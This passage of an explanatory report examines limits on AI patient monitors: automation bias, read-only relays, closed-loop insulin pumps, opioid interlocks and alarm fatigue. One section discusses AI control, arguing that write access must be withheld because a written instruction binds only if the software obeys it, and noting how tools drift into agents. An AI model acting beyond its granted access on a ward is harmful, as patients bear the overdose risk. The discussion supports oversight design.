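Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the images that the software had labelled wrongly. The software only sorted images into categories, and the radiologists were free to ignore it. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. An error rate of 30% straight after ten correct answers is also unusually likely to mislead readers of the images.

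Morey, Rayo and Woods studied nurses and vital signs, which is much closer to the invented patient. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), they describe an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated, from 1 to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. They did this in four conditions:

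- with no AI;
- with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention;
- with AI annotations highlighting the relevant vital signs;
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

Good performance meant high concern for the emergencies and low concern for the other patients. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Nurses without AI had easily handled some of the cases where the predictions were misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. Participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong.

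These results are the strongest reason for a monitor to leave out risk scores, and a somewhat weaker reason to leave out highlighting. But they also show a large benefit when the software is right. A rough calculation from the middle of each range suggests that average performance would fall only if more than about a third of predictions were as misleading as the worst ones, so a reasonably accurate score would probably help on average. Morey and colleagues object to judging such tools by averages, however, because many small improvements can hide a few missed emergencies. A hospital would need to know how often its own score is badly wrong, and for which patients, before it could weigh the improvements against the missed emergencies.

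Software that performs well does not always help the doctors who use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement in performance on patient care tasks.

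Doctors can also be hard to mislead. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin. The doctors prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They then saw a dose that supposedly came from an AI and was about to be given automatically by a machine. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% if requests for a senior doctor's opinion are counted.

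The errors were easier to catch than in the mammogram experiment because the research team had invented extreme doses, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they wrote down their own dose before seeing the AI's. That order may matter for a ward that wants both a relay and a score, since a nurse who has already read the numbers has something to compare the score with. Even under these conditions, human approval was a useful but imperfect check on the automated dose. The doctors would have let 17% of the unsafe doses through and stopped 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking showed that they did not look more at the patient's monitor or chart after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one.

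### Fewer means of action, fewer ways to do harm

Unlike the experiments, which concern how people react to automation, the argument from AI safety concerns what the software can do. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system without goals or means of action is much less dangerous. On a ward, it is mainly the means of action that matter. A relay can harm the patient only by misleading staff with a wrong, late or missing reading, whatever goes wrong inside the software, so nobody has to predict every fault in advance. A program that can also change the pump's settings could give an overdose while the nurse is in another room.

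The same reasoning supports enforcing the limit by withholding write access, because software with no connection to the pump cannot change its settings. An instruction not to change them works only if the software follows it.

A monitor with few ways to cause harm does not necessarily make a ward safer. If an opioid is slowing a patient's breathing, a monitor that cannot act cannot stop the pump delivering the drug. Counting only the harms a machine causes leaves out those it could have prevented, and the AI safety argument provides no way to compare the two.

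A further objection is that useful tools tend to turn into agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues this about "tool AI", meaning AI that only informs people. With a tool, a person has to read the output, decide and act. An agent avoids that delay, so it is faster and cheaper to use. Branwen also argues that systems get better at informing people when they can choose their own actions, including which information to look at.

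This could happen to the relay. After a nurse misses the 04:00 readings, the hospital adds a red flag. A few nurses miss the flag, so the hospital starts sending messages to their phones, then adds a button to the messages for pausing the pump. When nobody presses the button in time one night, someone proposes pausing the pump automatically. Each change addresses a real problem, and nobody decides to build an agent. Ragusa and colleagues' review is consistent with this account, since nearly all the systems it covered did more than sense, predict or pass on data, but it cannot show whether any of them began as simpler tools.

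*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) describes generative AI as automating all four stages at once. A relay that uses a general language model to present readings therefore contains software that can also explain them and recommend a treatment, and a small change to its instructions may be enough to make it do so. The same commentary notes that researchers established the classic effects of automation with trained operators in narrow domains, so nobody yet knows how well those effects carry over to generative AI.

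Branwen's argument is a reason for a hospital to guard the limit rather than evidence that the limit was wrong. The specification can require a new safety assessment whenever someone adds an output, connects another program or gives the relay a new permission. The assessment should cover the whole path from reading to treatment, because each addition looks harmless on its own.

### Where a relay fits on a scale for medical language models

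If the relay uses a language model, a published scale can help a buyer and a supplier describe its limits. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) divides medical language models into four levels of autonomy and matches each level to the tests it needs. The examples below apply the levels to the invented patient.

| Level | What the model may do | Example request |
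|---|---|---|
| L0: inform | Explain medical ideas without advice for a particular patient | "What does oxygen saturation measure?" |
| L1: transform and aggregate | Extract, organise and combine data | "List the 04:00 readings." |
| L2: support decisions | Recommend, without acting | "Should the pump stay on?" |
| L3: act under supervision | Plan, and prepare actions for a person to review | "Draft an order to stop the pump for the doctor to sign." |

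A relay-only monitor fits best at L1, because all its outputs are about individual patients and the more cautious-looking L0 excludes such outputs. L1 is still broader than a relay, since it also includes summaries, which fail the agreement question, and combining a patient's data with guidelines, which would let the model print the normal range for breathing rate beside the patient's 9 breaths per minute.

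Some kinds of interpretation do not fit clearly on the scale. A NEWS2 total is an interpretation, but it could pass as L1 because a program can calculate it from structured data. Ye and colleagues put triage decisions at L2, so a list sorted by urgency probably belongs there. A pump that stops itself is beyond the scale because L3 requires human review.

A contract that specifies "L1" should therefore also rule out summaries, scores and comparisons with normal ranges. The scale is more useful for choosing tests. For L1, Ye and colleagues recommend checking that the output covers all key fields and that each item can be traced to its source. For the invented patient, this means checking that all five 04:00 readings appear, the missing consciousness check is shown as missing, and each number matches its source record.

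## Ruling out changes to medication, and judging the exceptions

A relay-only monitor must not start, stop or adjust any drug. Keeping scores and flags out of a monitor is debatable, because they often help nurses. The case against letting a general AI monitor change doses is much stronger, and a hospital can enforce a ban on dose changes more easily. However, insulin pumps that set their own doses have done well in trials, and some opioid pumps stop when the patient's breathing slows.

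### Why a dose is different from a display

A nurse who doubts a reading can take it again, but nobody can take back a dose of morphine once it is in the bloodstream. The drug naloxone reverses the effect of opioids on breathing, although *Defining, Evaluating, and Managing Postoperative Respiratory Depression* reports that, according to the experts consulted, it also increases pain. Many other drugs have no antidote. Drugs also take time to act, so software that checks the patient too soon might give a second dose before the first has worked.

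When software controls the dose, a false reading can injure the patient even if no one believed it. *Towards Assurance of a Patient Specific Network of Medical Devices* contains a hazard analysis of an opioid pump controlled by an oximeter, which measures oxygen saturation. If the oximeter reading is wrong, the software can classify a patient in danger as healthy and signal the pump to continue as normal.

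The monitor also lacks most of the information a doctor considers when choosing a dose. Vital signs do not show whether the hypothetical patient has chronic lung disease or took a sleeping pill at midnight, nor do they show the goals of care. A dying patient may have agreed with the doctors to accept slower breathing in return for pain relief, and software that cut the opioid would undo that decision.

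Access to the patient's record would only partly solve this, because medication lists are often wrong or incomplete. AI for checking them is at an early stage. Only one of the studies that Tabja Bortesi and colleagues reviewed tested a tool with users. Even a complete record would not show the right dose. In *Intravenous Infusion Safety Initiative*, Maddox, Danello and colleagues describe safer drug pumps at a hospital group in Georgia. They point out that responses to opioids vary greatly and that a correct, properly programmed dose can still suppress breathing.

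Automatic changes also make it unclear who is responsible for the dose. A doctor's order carries the doctor's name, but if a monitor halves the dose at 04:00, the responsible person might be the surgeon who ordered the pump, the nurse on duty, the manager who approved the rule or the developer who wrote it. Slides from the University of Pennsylvania on connecting an opioid pump to other devices list a similar regulatory challenge, which is that it is unclear who counts as the manufacturer of the combined system.

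Finally, a machine that adjusts treatment can hide the patient's decline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes this danger in its 2023 guidance for manufacturers of such machines, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. If the machine keeps a vital sign steady by giving more and more treatment, the bedside alarm may never sound, and staff may not notice that the patient is getting worse.

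### How many doses false readings would change

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and a monitor reads each patient's oxygen saturation every five minutes, which makes 8,640 readings a day. In 1% of the readings, the patient's saturation really is below the ward's limit. The sensor detects 95% of these cases, and 4% of the other readings are falsely low.

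- True desaturations: 1% of 8,640 is about 86, and the sensor catches about 82 of them.
- False desaturations: 4% of the remaining 8,554 readings is about 342.
- Total low readings: about 424, of which 342, or 81%, are false.

The sensor is right 96% of the time, but four out of five low readings are false because true desaturations are rare. If 10% of readings were true desaturations, only about 27% of low readings would be false.

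If software paused a patient's opioid pump for 15 minutes after every low reading, each patient would have about 11 false pauses a day and would lose access to pain relief for nearly three hours if the pauses did not overlap. If the software gave naloxone instead, patients on the ward would get 342 unnecessary injections a day. False readings come in runs, because a slipped probe stays slipped until someone fixes it, so the 342 readings would come from fewer separate faults. But software that acted on every reading could still change the dose several times because of one loose probe.

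A second signal can remove many of these errors. Capnography, for example, measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath and can count breaths. Suppose the software acts only when both signals are abnormal, and the second is as accurate as the first.

| Rule for changing a dose | True desaturations acted on | False readings acted on | Share of changes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low saturation alone | 82 | 342 | 81% |
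| Both signals, with independent errors | 78 | 14 | 15% |
| Both signals, if half of the false saturation readings come with a false second signal | 78 | 171 | 69% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, the false changes fall from 342 to 14, because both sensors have to be wrong at once, which happens in 0.16% of readings (4% of 4%). But the software then misses about 8 true desaturations a day instead of 4.

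The last row shows how much depends on the two signals being independent. The pulse from the same finger probe would be a poor second signal, since a slipped probe can spoil both readings. A restless patient can disturb even two separate sensors. The second sensor may also be less accurate than the first. In *Home Monitoring of High-Risk Individuals Receiving Opioids Post Orthopedic Surgery*, condensation in the capnography tube made its alarms less reliable than those of the oximeter. The two signals also have to indicate the same problem. A patient with pneumonia may have low saturation and fast breathing, so a rule that also requires slow breathing would miss the pneumonia.

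Whether 14 false changes a day are acceptable depends on what each one does. Many wards could probably tolerate 14 short pauses of an opioid pump among 30 patients, but no ward should accept 14 unnecessary injections.

### Enforcing the ban

A hospital can build the ban into the relay's connections with four measures.

- **No write access.** The relay's account can read vital signs, but the ordering system and the pumps refuse every command from it. If the hospital also wants to file the readings in the patient's record, a separate program should do the filing.
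- **Separate credentials.** The relay has its own account. It does not borrow a nurse's login or share an account with other hospital software that can enter orders. Someone who steals the relay's password can then read vital signs but not change a prescription.
- **One-way data flow.** The devices send copies of their readings to the relay over a link with no return path, so the relay cannot reach a pump even if someone gives it the wrong permissions. It can still answer a nurse's question from its copies, but it cannot ask a device to resend a missing reading.
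- **A log.** For machines that adjust treatment, the FDA recommends that manufacturers consider recording the system's variables, its changes of mode and what clinicians did, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure. A relay needs a simpler log of the readings it received, what it displayed and any command that another system refused. The hospital should keep the log where the relay cannot alter it.

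The alternative is a written instruction to the software, such as "never change a medication order". Suppose a faulty update makes the relay try to halve the patient's opioid dose. If the instruction is the only safeguard, the pump accepts the command, and staff may find out only when the patient complains of pain. If the relay has no write access, the pump rejects the command and the log shows that something is wrong.

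An access limit is also easier to test than an instruction. A technician can send a dose change from the relay's account to a spare pump, confirm that the pump rejects it, and repeat the test after every update. To test an instruction, the technician has to try many situations and hope that the software behaves the same way in the rest, which is especially uncertain with a language model. An instruction is still useful because it covers what access limits cannot, such as a message advising the nurse to change the dose.

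### Insulin pumps that set the dose

The FDA's guidance covers closed-loop devices, which adjust treatment automatically based on their own measurements. These devices have a sensor, an algorithm that calculates the adjustment, and an actuator, such as a pump, that delivers it. The patient's response changes the next measurement, which closes the loop. The FDA's examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen based on the patient's oxygen saturation and systems that adjust drugs based on blood pressure.

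In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose under the skin and a pump adjusts the insulin dose in response. Many systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to enter meals. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 randomised trials covering 786 adults. Automated delivery increased the share of time that patients spent in the normal glucose range by 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 27), or more than five hours a day.

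Trials in type 1 diabetes found smaller but still substantial gains. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven randomised trials of one hybrid system and found a gain of about 12 points. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial by Wadwa and colleagues with 102 children aged 2 to 5, which also found a gain of about 12 points, or three hours a day.

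The main danger is too much insulin, which can lower blood glucose enough to make a person unconscious. In the seven trials of the hybrid system, the time spent with low glucose during the day did not change significantly, so the better control does not seem to have come from overdosing. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a fully automatic system for 20 days and conventional treatment for another 20. They spent 53% of the time in the target range with the automatic system and 38% without it, and slightly less time with low glucose. One patient had a severe episode of low glucose during the automatic period, while the algorithm was not running. The episode is little evidence of how well the algorithm chooses doses, but it shows that staff and patients need a plan for when the algorithm stops.

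These results refute any claim that a machine should never increase a dose, but Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* that studies in type 2 diabetes are few and often small. Insulin is also unusually well suited to automation because the sensor measures what the drug is meant to control. An opioid is meant to control pain, which no vital sign measures reliably. Oxygen saturation can reveal a dangerous side effect of the opioid, so it can help to decide when to stop the pump, but not how much pain relief the patient needs.

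### What regulators expect of these devices

The FDA's nonbinding guidance shows how much work it takes to automate dosing. It recommends that manufacturers study how different patients respond to the treatment, how long the response takes, and what might disturb it, such as other drugs, meals or movement. If doctors normally base the dosing decision on a full assessment of the patient but the device will use a single measurement, the manufacturer should identify that difference.

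The guidance also suggests limits on the highest dose, the total dose over time and how fast the dose can change. The total should include any drug the patient has received but not yet responded to. The device should detect faults and switch to a fallback mode, a predefined state that lets staff take over safely.

For much of the detail, the FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing these controllers. It covers fallback modes, alarms, logging and the analysis of disturbances. Under the standard, manufacturers also specify how the system responds to a change, including how quickly it reacts, how far it overshoots the target and how long it takes to settle.

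A sensor that is accurate enough for a display may not be accurate enough to control a treatment. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an oximeter and a pump that work well separately will be safe when software relays the oximeter's readings to the pump.

### Opioid pumps that stop themselves

An interlock that stops an opioid pump has a simpler task than an insulin controller because it does not have to choose a dose. mLab's *Physiological Control Systems* describes a design, studied by a University of Pennsylvania laboratory, in which an oximeter sends oxygen saturation and heart rate to a supervising program that can signal the pump to stop. Without that signal, the pump keeps delivering the drug at its programmed rate.

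The weakness is that the signal may not arrive. *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems* reports that a simple controller from earlier research did not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures, but a more complex one did. *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* describes a design that stays safe when the network fails. One way to do this is to have the pump run only while it keeps receiving permission and stop when the permission expires. These safety results come from mathematical models, which may leave out some of what happens to real patients.

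Interlocks are already on sale. According to BD's *Pain Management Portfolio FAQs* (2016), the company's Alaris pump can pause when breathing rate or oxygen saturation falls below a limit set by the hospital. The pump then sounds an alarm, disables the patient's button, and stays paused until a clinician attends to the alarm at the pump and the readings recover. The hospital has to turn the function on for each drug. LSUHSC's *Alaris® PCA module*, a training page for nurses, explains how staff can turn it off without turning off the monitoring, so a ward could own these pumps and have no working interlock. BD also says the function does not replace a clinician's assessment.

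In *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*, Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested a different pump on 19 women in Singapore after gynaecological surgery. It paused when oxygen saturation or heart rate crossed a safety limit, or when it received no readings for 15 seconds. If the readings had recovered by the end of the pause, the pump started again but made the patient wait longer between doses; otherwise, it sounded an alarm. Critically abnormal readings caused an emergency stop, after which a clinician or nurse had to see the patient and restart the pump.

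Fourteen of the women had at least one pause and ten had an emergency stop. None had a clinically significant respiratory event, and all were satisfied with their treatment. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the pump prevented harm or whether the pauses caused extra pain. It also excluded people with sleep apnoea or significant lung disease, who are at higher risk from opioids. Only two women had a saturation below 90% for more than a minute, so some of the emergency stops probably followed brief or false readings. Sng and colleagues acknowledge that artefacts could cause false alerts.

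The case for an interlock is that slow breathing in a patient on an opioid pump is dangerous and easy to miss. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* reports a 2.3% incidence of opioid-induced respiratory depression and notes that it can lead to respiratory arrest. Nurses usually check for it occasionally, but a check can rouse the patient and briefly speed up their breathing. The nurse may then record a reassuring rate for a patient whose breathing slows again after the nurse leaves.

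### Why stopping a drug differs from increasing it

Wrongly stopping the hypothetical patient's opioid pump usually leaves more time to correct the mistake than wrongly increasing the dose. If a false reading stops the pump, the patient may wake in pain but can call the nurse, who can restart it. If software wrongly increases the dose, the patient may become too drowsy to call anyone and may stop breathing before the nurse's next visit.

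If an interlock fails to stop the pump, the patient gets the same dose as they would from an ordinary pump. The patient may still be worse off, because nurses who rely on the interlock may check less often, a form of automation bias.

Stopping an opioid pump also has limited benefit, because it does not remove the drug already in the body, and a patient too drowsy to press the button gets no more doses anyway. The interlock helps most when the pump also delivers a continuous background dose or when someone else presses the button. BD offers hospitals a sticker that tells families to leave the button to the patient.

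The pump in Singapore paused when saturation fell below 95%, so it would have paused the invented patient's opioid by 03:00, when the reading was 94%. A pump set to the limits in BD's examples, a breathing rate of 3 and a saturation of 88%, would still be running at 04:00, when the patient's breathing rate was 9 and saturation was 91%. BD gives these numbers to explain the settings and does not recommend them for any patient.

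Setting a higher minimum breathing rate identifies more patients with slow breathing but also stops more pumps. *Nocturnal respiratory abnormalities among ward-level postoperative patients* cites one study in which 41% of patients receiving opioids after surgery had rates below 10 breaths per minute, and another in which 1.4% had rates below 6. The studies covered different patients, so the choice of minimum may not explain the whole difference, but a hospital that sets it at 10 should expect many pauses.

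The interlock also has to monitor the right measurement. Suppose the nurse gives the invented patient oxygen at 04:05, and the saturation rises to 96% while the breathing rate stays at 9. An interlock that monitored only saturation might let the pump restart, even though the opioid was still slowing the patient's breathing.

Besides stopping, the Singapore pump could shorten the wait between doses if the patient's vital signs were normal and they needed more pain relief. A falsely normal reading could therefore give the patient access to more opioid than a fixed setting would. A hospital should ask whether an "interlock" can increase the dose or only reduce it, and demand stronger evidence for one that can increase it.

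Stopping a drug is not always the safer choice. Some patients in intensive care need a continuous infusion to keep up their blood pressure and could collapse within minutes without it. The FDA's guidance allows for such cases. In one of its examples, a device whose sensor has come loose warns the user and continues the treatment at a preset level.

### What a general AI monitor lacks

Closed-loop insulin systems and opioid interlocks have four things that a general AI monitor lacks.

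- **A narrow task.** An insulin system adjusts one drug to one main measurement. An interlock decides only whether a pump may run. A general monitor covers patients with many illnesses and drugs, so its developers cannot list everything that might mislead it.
- **A tested controller.** Engineers can test a controller against noisy sensors, pump faults and unusual patients, and check each response against a specification. Good answers to questions about vital signs are not evidence that an AI model can control a drug. The FDA says that its guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers who use it to discuss their design and test plan with the agency.
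- **A defined fallback.** The designers have decided in advance what happens when readings disappear. A general monitor that loses the signal halfway through changing a dose has no such plan unless someone designs one for that drug.
- **Regulatory review.** The manufacturer has to justify the whole path from sensor to dose. In the United States, software that avoids regulation because it only displays data may not control devices at all.

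If a hospital wants the invented patient's pump to stop automatically, it should buy a pump with a reviewed interlock and leave the relay's permissions unchanged. The relay could still display "Pump paused, 04:00" next to the vital signs, because that reports what the pump did without judging it.

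## Deciding who raises the alarm when a reading is dangerous

The ban on calling staff about dangerous readings is the most disputed limit on a relay-only monitor. A wrong dose can injure the patient, but a wrong call usually just sends a nurse to the bed unnecessarily, so the argument against automatic dose changes does not apply to calls. Without calls, a relay can meet its specification by displaying the 04:00 readings correctly on a screen that nobody is watching, which makes the patient no safer. The main argument for the ban is that nurses who get too many calls answer them more slowly or stop answering, and then miss the one that mattered.

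### How urgent the 04:00 readings are

NEWS2 offers an outside standard for judging what should happen to the invented patient.

| | 02:00 | 03:00 | 04:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Breathing room air | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consciousness | 0 | 0 | 0 if alert, 3 if drowsy |
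| **Total** | **0** | **1** | **4 or 7** |

The ward nurse usually decides what to do next when the total is 4, but under the Royal College of Physicians' chart, the 3 for saturation is enough by itself to call for an urgent review by the patient's medical team. A total of 7 would call for an emergency response.

Only someone who speaks to the patient can tell which response applies, so at 04:00 the patient needs a nurse at the bedside soon.

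### Four ways to connect a reading to a person

| Design | Who decides that a reading is dangerous | What happens at 04:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent display | The nurse who looks at it | The readings appear and nobody gets a call |
| Forwarded alarm | Whoever set the limits on the bedside monitor | A call goes out if the patient has a monitor and a reading has crossed its limit |
| Fixed threshold | The clinician or committee that chose the number | A call goes out if the limit is "below 92%", but not if it is "below 90%" |
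| System's own judgement | The software | A call may go out at 03:00, at 04:00 or not at all |

The silent display is a relay. A system that forwards alarms can also be one, because "Bedside monitor alarm: saturation below 92%, 04:00" is a report of what another device did, like "Pump paused, 04:00". But it has to forward every alarm, because holding back those that look like artefacts would involve interpreting them. Forwarding alarms may also change the product's legal classification. A notice that the data feed has failed is a separate matter because it concerns the equipment, not the patient.

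Fixed thresholds and NEWS2 totals both count as interpretation. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of ward systems, classifies alerts as threshold-based, score-based or AI-based. Thresholds and scores belong together here because in both cases people choose the rule in advance and anyone can check whether the software followed it.

A system that escalates on its own judgement assesses the readings, perhaps along with the patient's drugs and history. It might detect at 03:00 that breathing rate and oxygen saturation had both fallen in a patient with an opioid pump, an hour before either crossed an ordinary limit. It might also attribute the slower breathing to sleep. If the relay uses a general language model, the developer's rules on emergencies may lead it to escalate on its own judgement, whatever the hospital intended.

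### Rules that would have missed this patient

A hospital that permits alerts still has to choose the limits that trigger them, and several published sets of limits would not have produced one for the hypothetical patient at 04:00.

| Rule | Relevant limits | Call at 04:00? |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's instruction | Saturation below 92% | Yes |
| NEWS2 | 3 points for any one sign | Yes |
| Trial in North Carolina | Saturation below 90%, heart rate above 110, mean arterial pressure below 65 | No |
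| Trial in London | Saturation below 85% for 90 seconds, or below 80% at once; breathing rate below 4 for 30 seconds | No |

The North Carolina limits come from *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026), and the London limits come from *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (Syan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The patient's mean arterial pressure is about 85 mmHg, so blood pressure would not have triggered an alert either. The London team chose wide limits and built-in delays to avoid false alerts from artefacts and brief changes. As a result, a patient who meets the NEWS2 threshold for an urgent review would not trigger an alert.

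Software that weighs several signs together can miss this patient too. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a system that decides when to escalate on a surgical ward. The formula combines penalties for low blood pressure, low saturation, fast breathing, fever, abnormal mental status and reduced urine output into an "escalation pressure" between 0 and 1. The system moves to closer watching at 0.4 and escalates at 0.6.

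In the simplest version of the formula, the invented patient has a penalty only for saturation, which gives a pressure of 0.24. Drowsiness would raise it to 0.32, still too low to trigger closer watching, although NEWS2 would by then require an emergency team. The formula has no penalty for slow breathing. The versions that include earlier readings give even lower pressures at 04:00, because the readings at 02:00 and 03:00 had no penalties.

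Subaharan and colleagues set the weights by judgement and tested the system only on synthetic patients. They intended the result to show staff how long concern had been rising, not to serve as a calibrated risk score. Still, readers can see the gap only because they published the formula. If a language model decided without a set formula, a hospital would have to run the case, probably several times, to find such a gap.

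### Too many alarms

Alarm fatigue means that staff who hear many alarms needing no action respond more slowly or miss alarms. Eske Aasvang, a Danish anaesthesiologist, told Medtech Insight that unfiltered monitoring produces around 200 alerts per patient per day. A nurse with 20 patients, which he says happens in some places, would get one about every 22 seconds. Aasvang co-founded WARD 24/7, a company whose software filters such alerts, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but his research group's data support the general point.

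*Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery* (Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2026) looked at 277 patients who recovered without complications in 30 days. The patients wore sensors on the ward for up to three days, and the staff could not see the readings. In half the patients, the longest unbroken spell with an oxygen saturation below 88% lasted 9 minutes or more, and in a quarter it lasted at least 31 minutes. A single reading that low would score 3 points on the usual NEWS2 scale.

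The 323 patients with complications had the same median, 9 minutes. Patients without complications had longer spells below 92%, with a median of 58 minutes against 40. Guldager and colleagues warn against concluding that short spells are safe for any particular patient. But on these figures, an alarm set at a fixed saturation would often sound for people who were recovering well.

The same Danish group (Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the time a patient spent beyond such a limit over 24 hours predicted a serious complication within 30 days. *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* combined six studies of hospital patients who wore sensors. It measured prediction with the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a patient who later had a complication had spent longer beyond the limit than a patient who did not. Random guessing would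 score 0.50, and limits based on the older NEWS chart scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

A total of one hour below 92% oxygen saturation flagged 81% of the patients who later had a serious complication and 83% of those who did not. An hour below 9 breaths per minute flagged 4% of each group.

These figures are weaker evidence against alarms than they seem. Of the 221 patients in the saturation analysis who had a complication, only 30 had it while still wearing the sensors. A limit that cannot predict an infection next week may still identify a patient who needs oxygen now. Some limits did much better for respiratory complications during monitoring, such as a heart rate above 104 for 36 minutes, which scored 0.82. However, only eight patients had such a complication, and Aagaard and colleagues tested thousands of limits, so some were bound to score well by chance.

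Monitoring systems can be set up to produce fewer alerts. Aagaard and colleagues cite earlier work in which requiring an abnormal reading to last for a set time removed more than 80% of alerts without missing more complications. In a pilot that Syan and colleagues cite, only about 15% of patients set off any alarm. Subaharan and colleagues cite a ward system that produced 0.4 alerts per clinician per shift. Alarm fatigue is therefore a stronger argument against careless alerts than against all alerts. But the wide limits and delays that reduce alerts would also miss the invented patient.

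### A second alarm for the same event

If the patient is on a bedside monitor, an alert from the relay may only distract the nurse, who hears the monitor's alarm, silences it, and then gets a message about the same reading. In the North Carolina trial, alerts that the patient's own nurse did not address went to other nurses on the floor and then to the unit manager. This is sensible in an emergency, but a false alert from a loose finger probe can also interrupt several people.

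UC Davis Health's experience with the BioButton, the chest sensor described earlier, shows how a second system can add too little to justify using it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts gave no specifics about changes in vital signs, and that she often followed them up and found nothing. Managers had told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that the first signs would be slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient, which the sensor did not measure.

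She said that nurses noticed very sick patients faster than the device did, and that the hospital stopped using it after about a year. The hospital gave a milder but consistent account, saying it had tried the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and did not adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over them.

This episode involved one unit and one product, and the alert was vague. An exact alert, such as "Breathing rate 9, saturation 91%, 04:00", would have given Beebe something to act on. The episode is evidence against opaque alerts on a unit that already has good monitoring, but it is weak evidence about alerts on a general ward where the patient has no monitor and the nurse comes every four hours.

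A false call can also do more harm than sending a nurse to the bed unnecessarily. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about an AI alert for sepsis in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen her dialysis catheter and refused because her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Although the alert did not itself deliver treatment, it started the protocol under which she nearly received the fluids. The hospital would not comment on the case.

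### When staff start to rely on silence

After six quiet months with a system that usually calls when something is wrong, a nurse may take the absence of a call as a sign that the patient is well. If the software has missed a problem or its limits are too wide, this form of automation bias leaves the nurse with less reason to check the patient than before the hospital installed the system.

A display that never sounds an alarm avoids that problem, because its silence carries no information. But managers may count the patient as "monitored" and reduce the nurse's rounds, even though nobody is assigned to watch the screen.

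### Readings that nobody responds to

However, there is evidence that occasional checks miss a great deal. Khanna and colleagues cite research in which patients wore continuous monitors that staff could not see. Nurses taking vital signs every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a whole hour. A relay would have displayed those readings, but the episodes would still have been missed unless somebody looked at the display during that hour.

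Trials of home monitoring for heart failure suggest that the response matters more than the data. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, compare three of them:

- In Tele-HF, patients reported by telephone every day. The average patient generated 35 alerts in six months that required staff to make contact, but the trial specified no procedure linking an alert to a response. Readmissions and deaths did not fall significantly.
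- BEAT-HF combined monitoring with health coaching after patients left hospital. It did not reduce readmissions within 180 days.
- TIM-HF2 had a telemedical centre with doctors on duty day and night who could change patients' drugs. Deaths fell by 30% (95% confidence interval 4% to 50%), and the benefit disappeared within a year of the service ending.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful trials swamped staff with unfiltered data. Nearly all of them work for AnsibleHealth, whose software does this filtering, and there are other possible explanations for the trials' results. The trials enrolled different patients, and daily weight, a main measurement in BEAT-HF, may be a poor predictor of worsening heart failure. All three trials also involved people at home, where help is further away than on a ward. Still, the comparison is evidence against a relay that sends readings to nobody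 in particular. It supports assigning staff to respond, which a hospital could do with a silent relay as well as with an alarm.

### Trials of alerts in hospital

Khanna and colleagues ran a trial on two surgical wards of about 25 beds each, where every patient wore a wrist device that measured vital signs continuously. For a year, the wards took turns using the readings and hiding them, switching about every four weeks. When a ward used the readings, they appeared at the bedside and the nursing station, and nurses received alerts on their phones. When it hid them, staff covered the devices and relied on checks every four hours.

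The analysis included 798 higher-risk patients. Over 48 hours, the median time with a saturation below 90% was 71 minutes with the readings in use and 104 minutes without. After adjustment for differences between patients, the reduction was about 14% (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%). Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not change significantly.

| Outcome | Readings and alerts in use (404 patients) | Readings hidden (394 patients) |
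|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 4 | 7 |
| Moved to intensive care | 21 | 31 |
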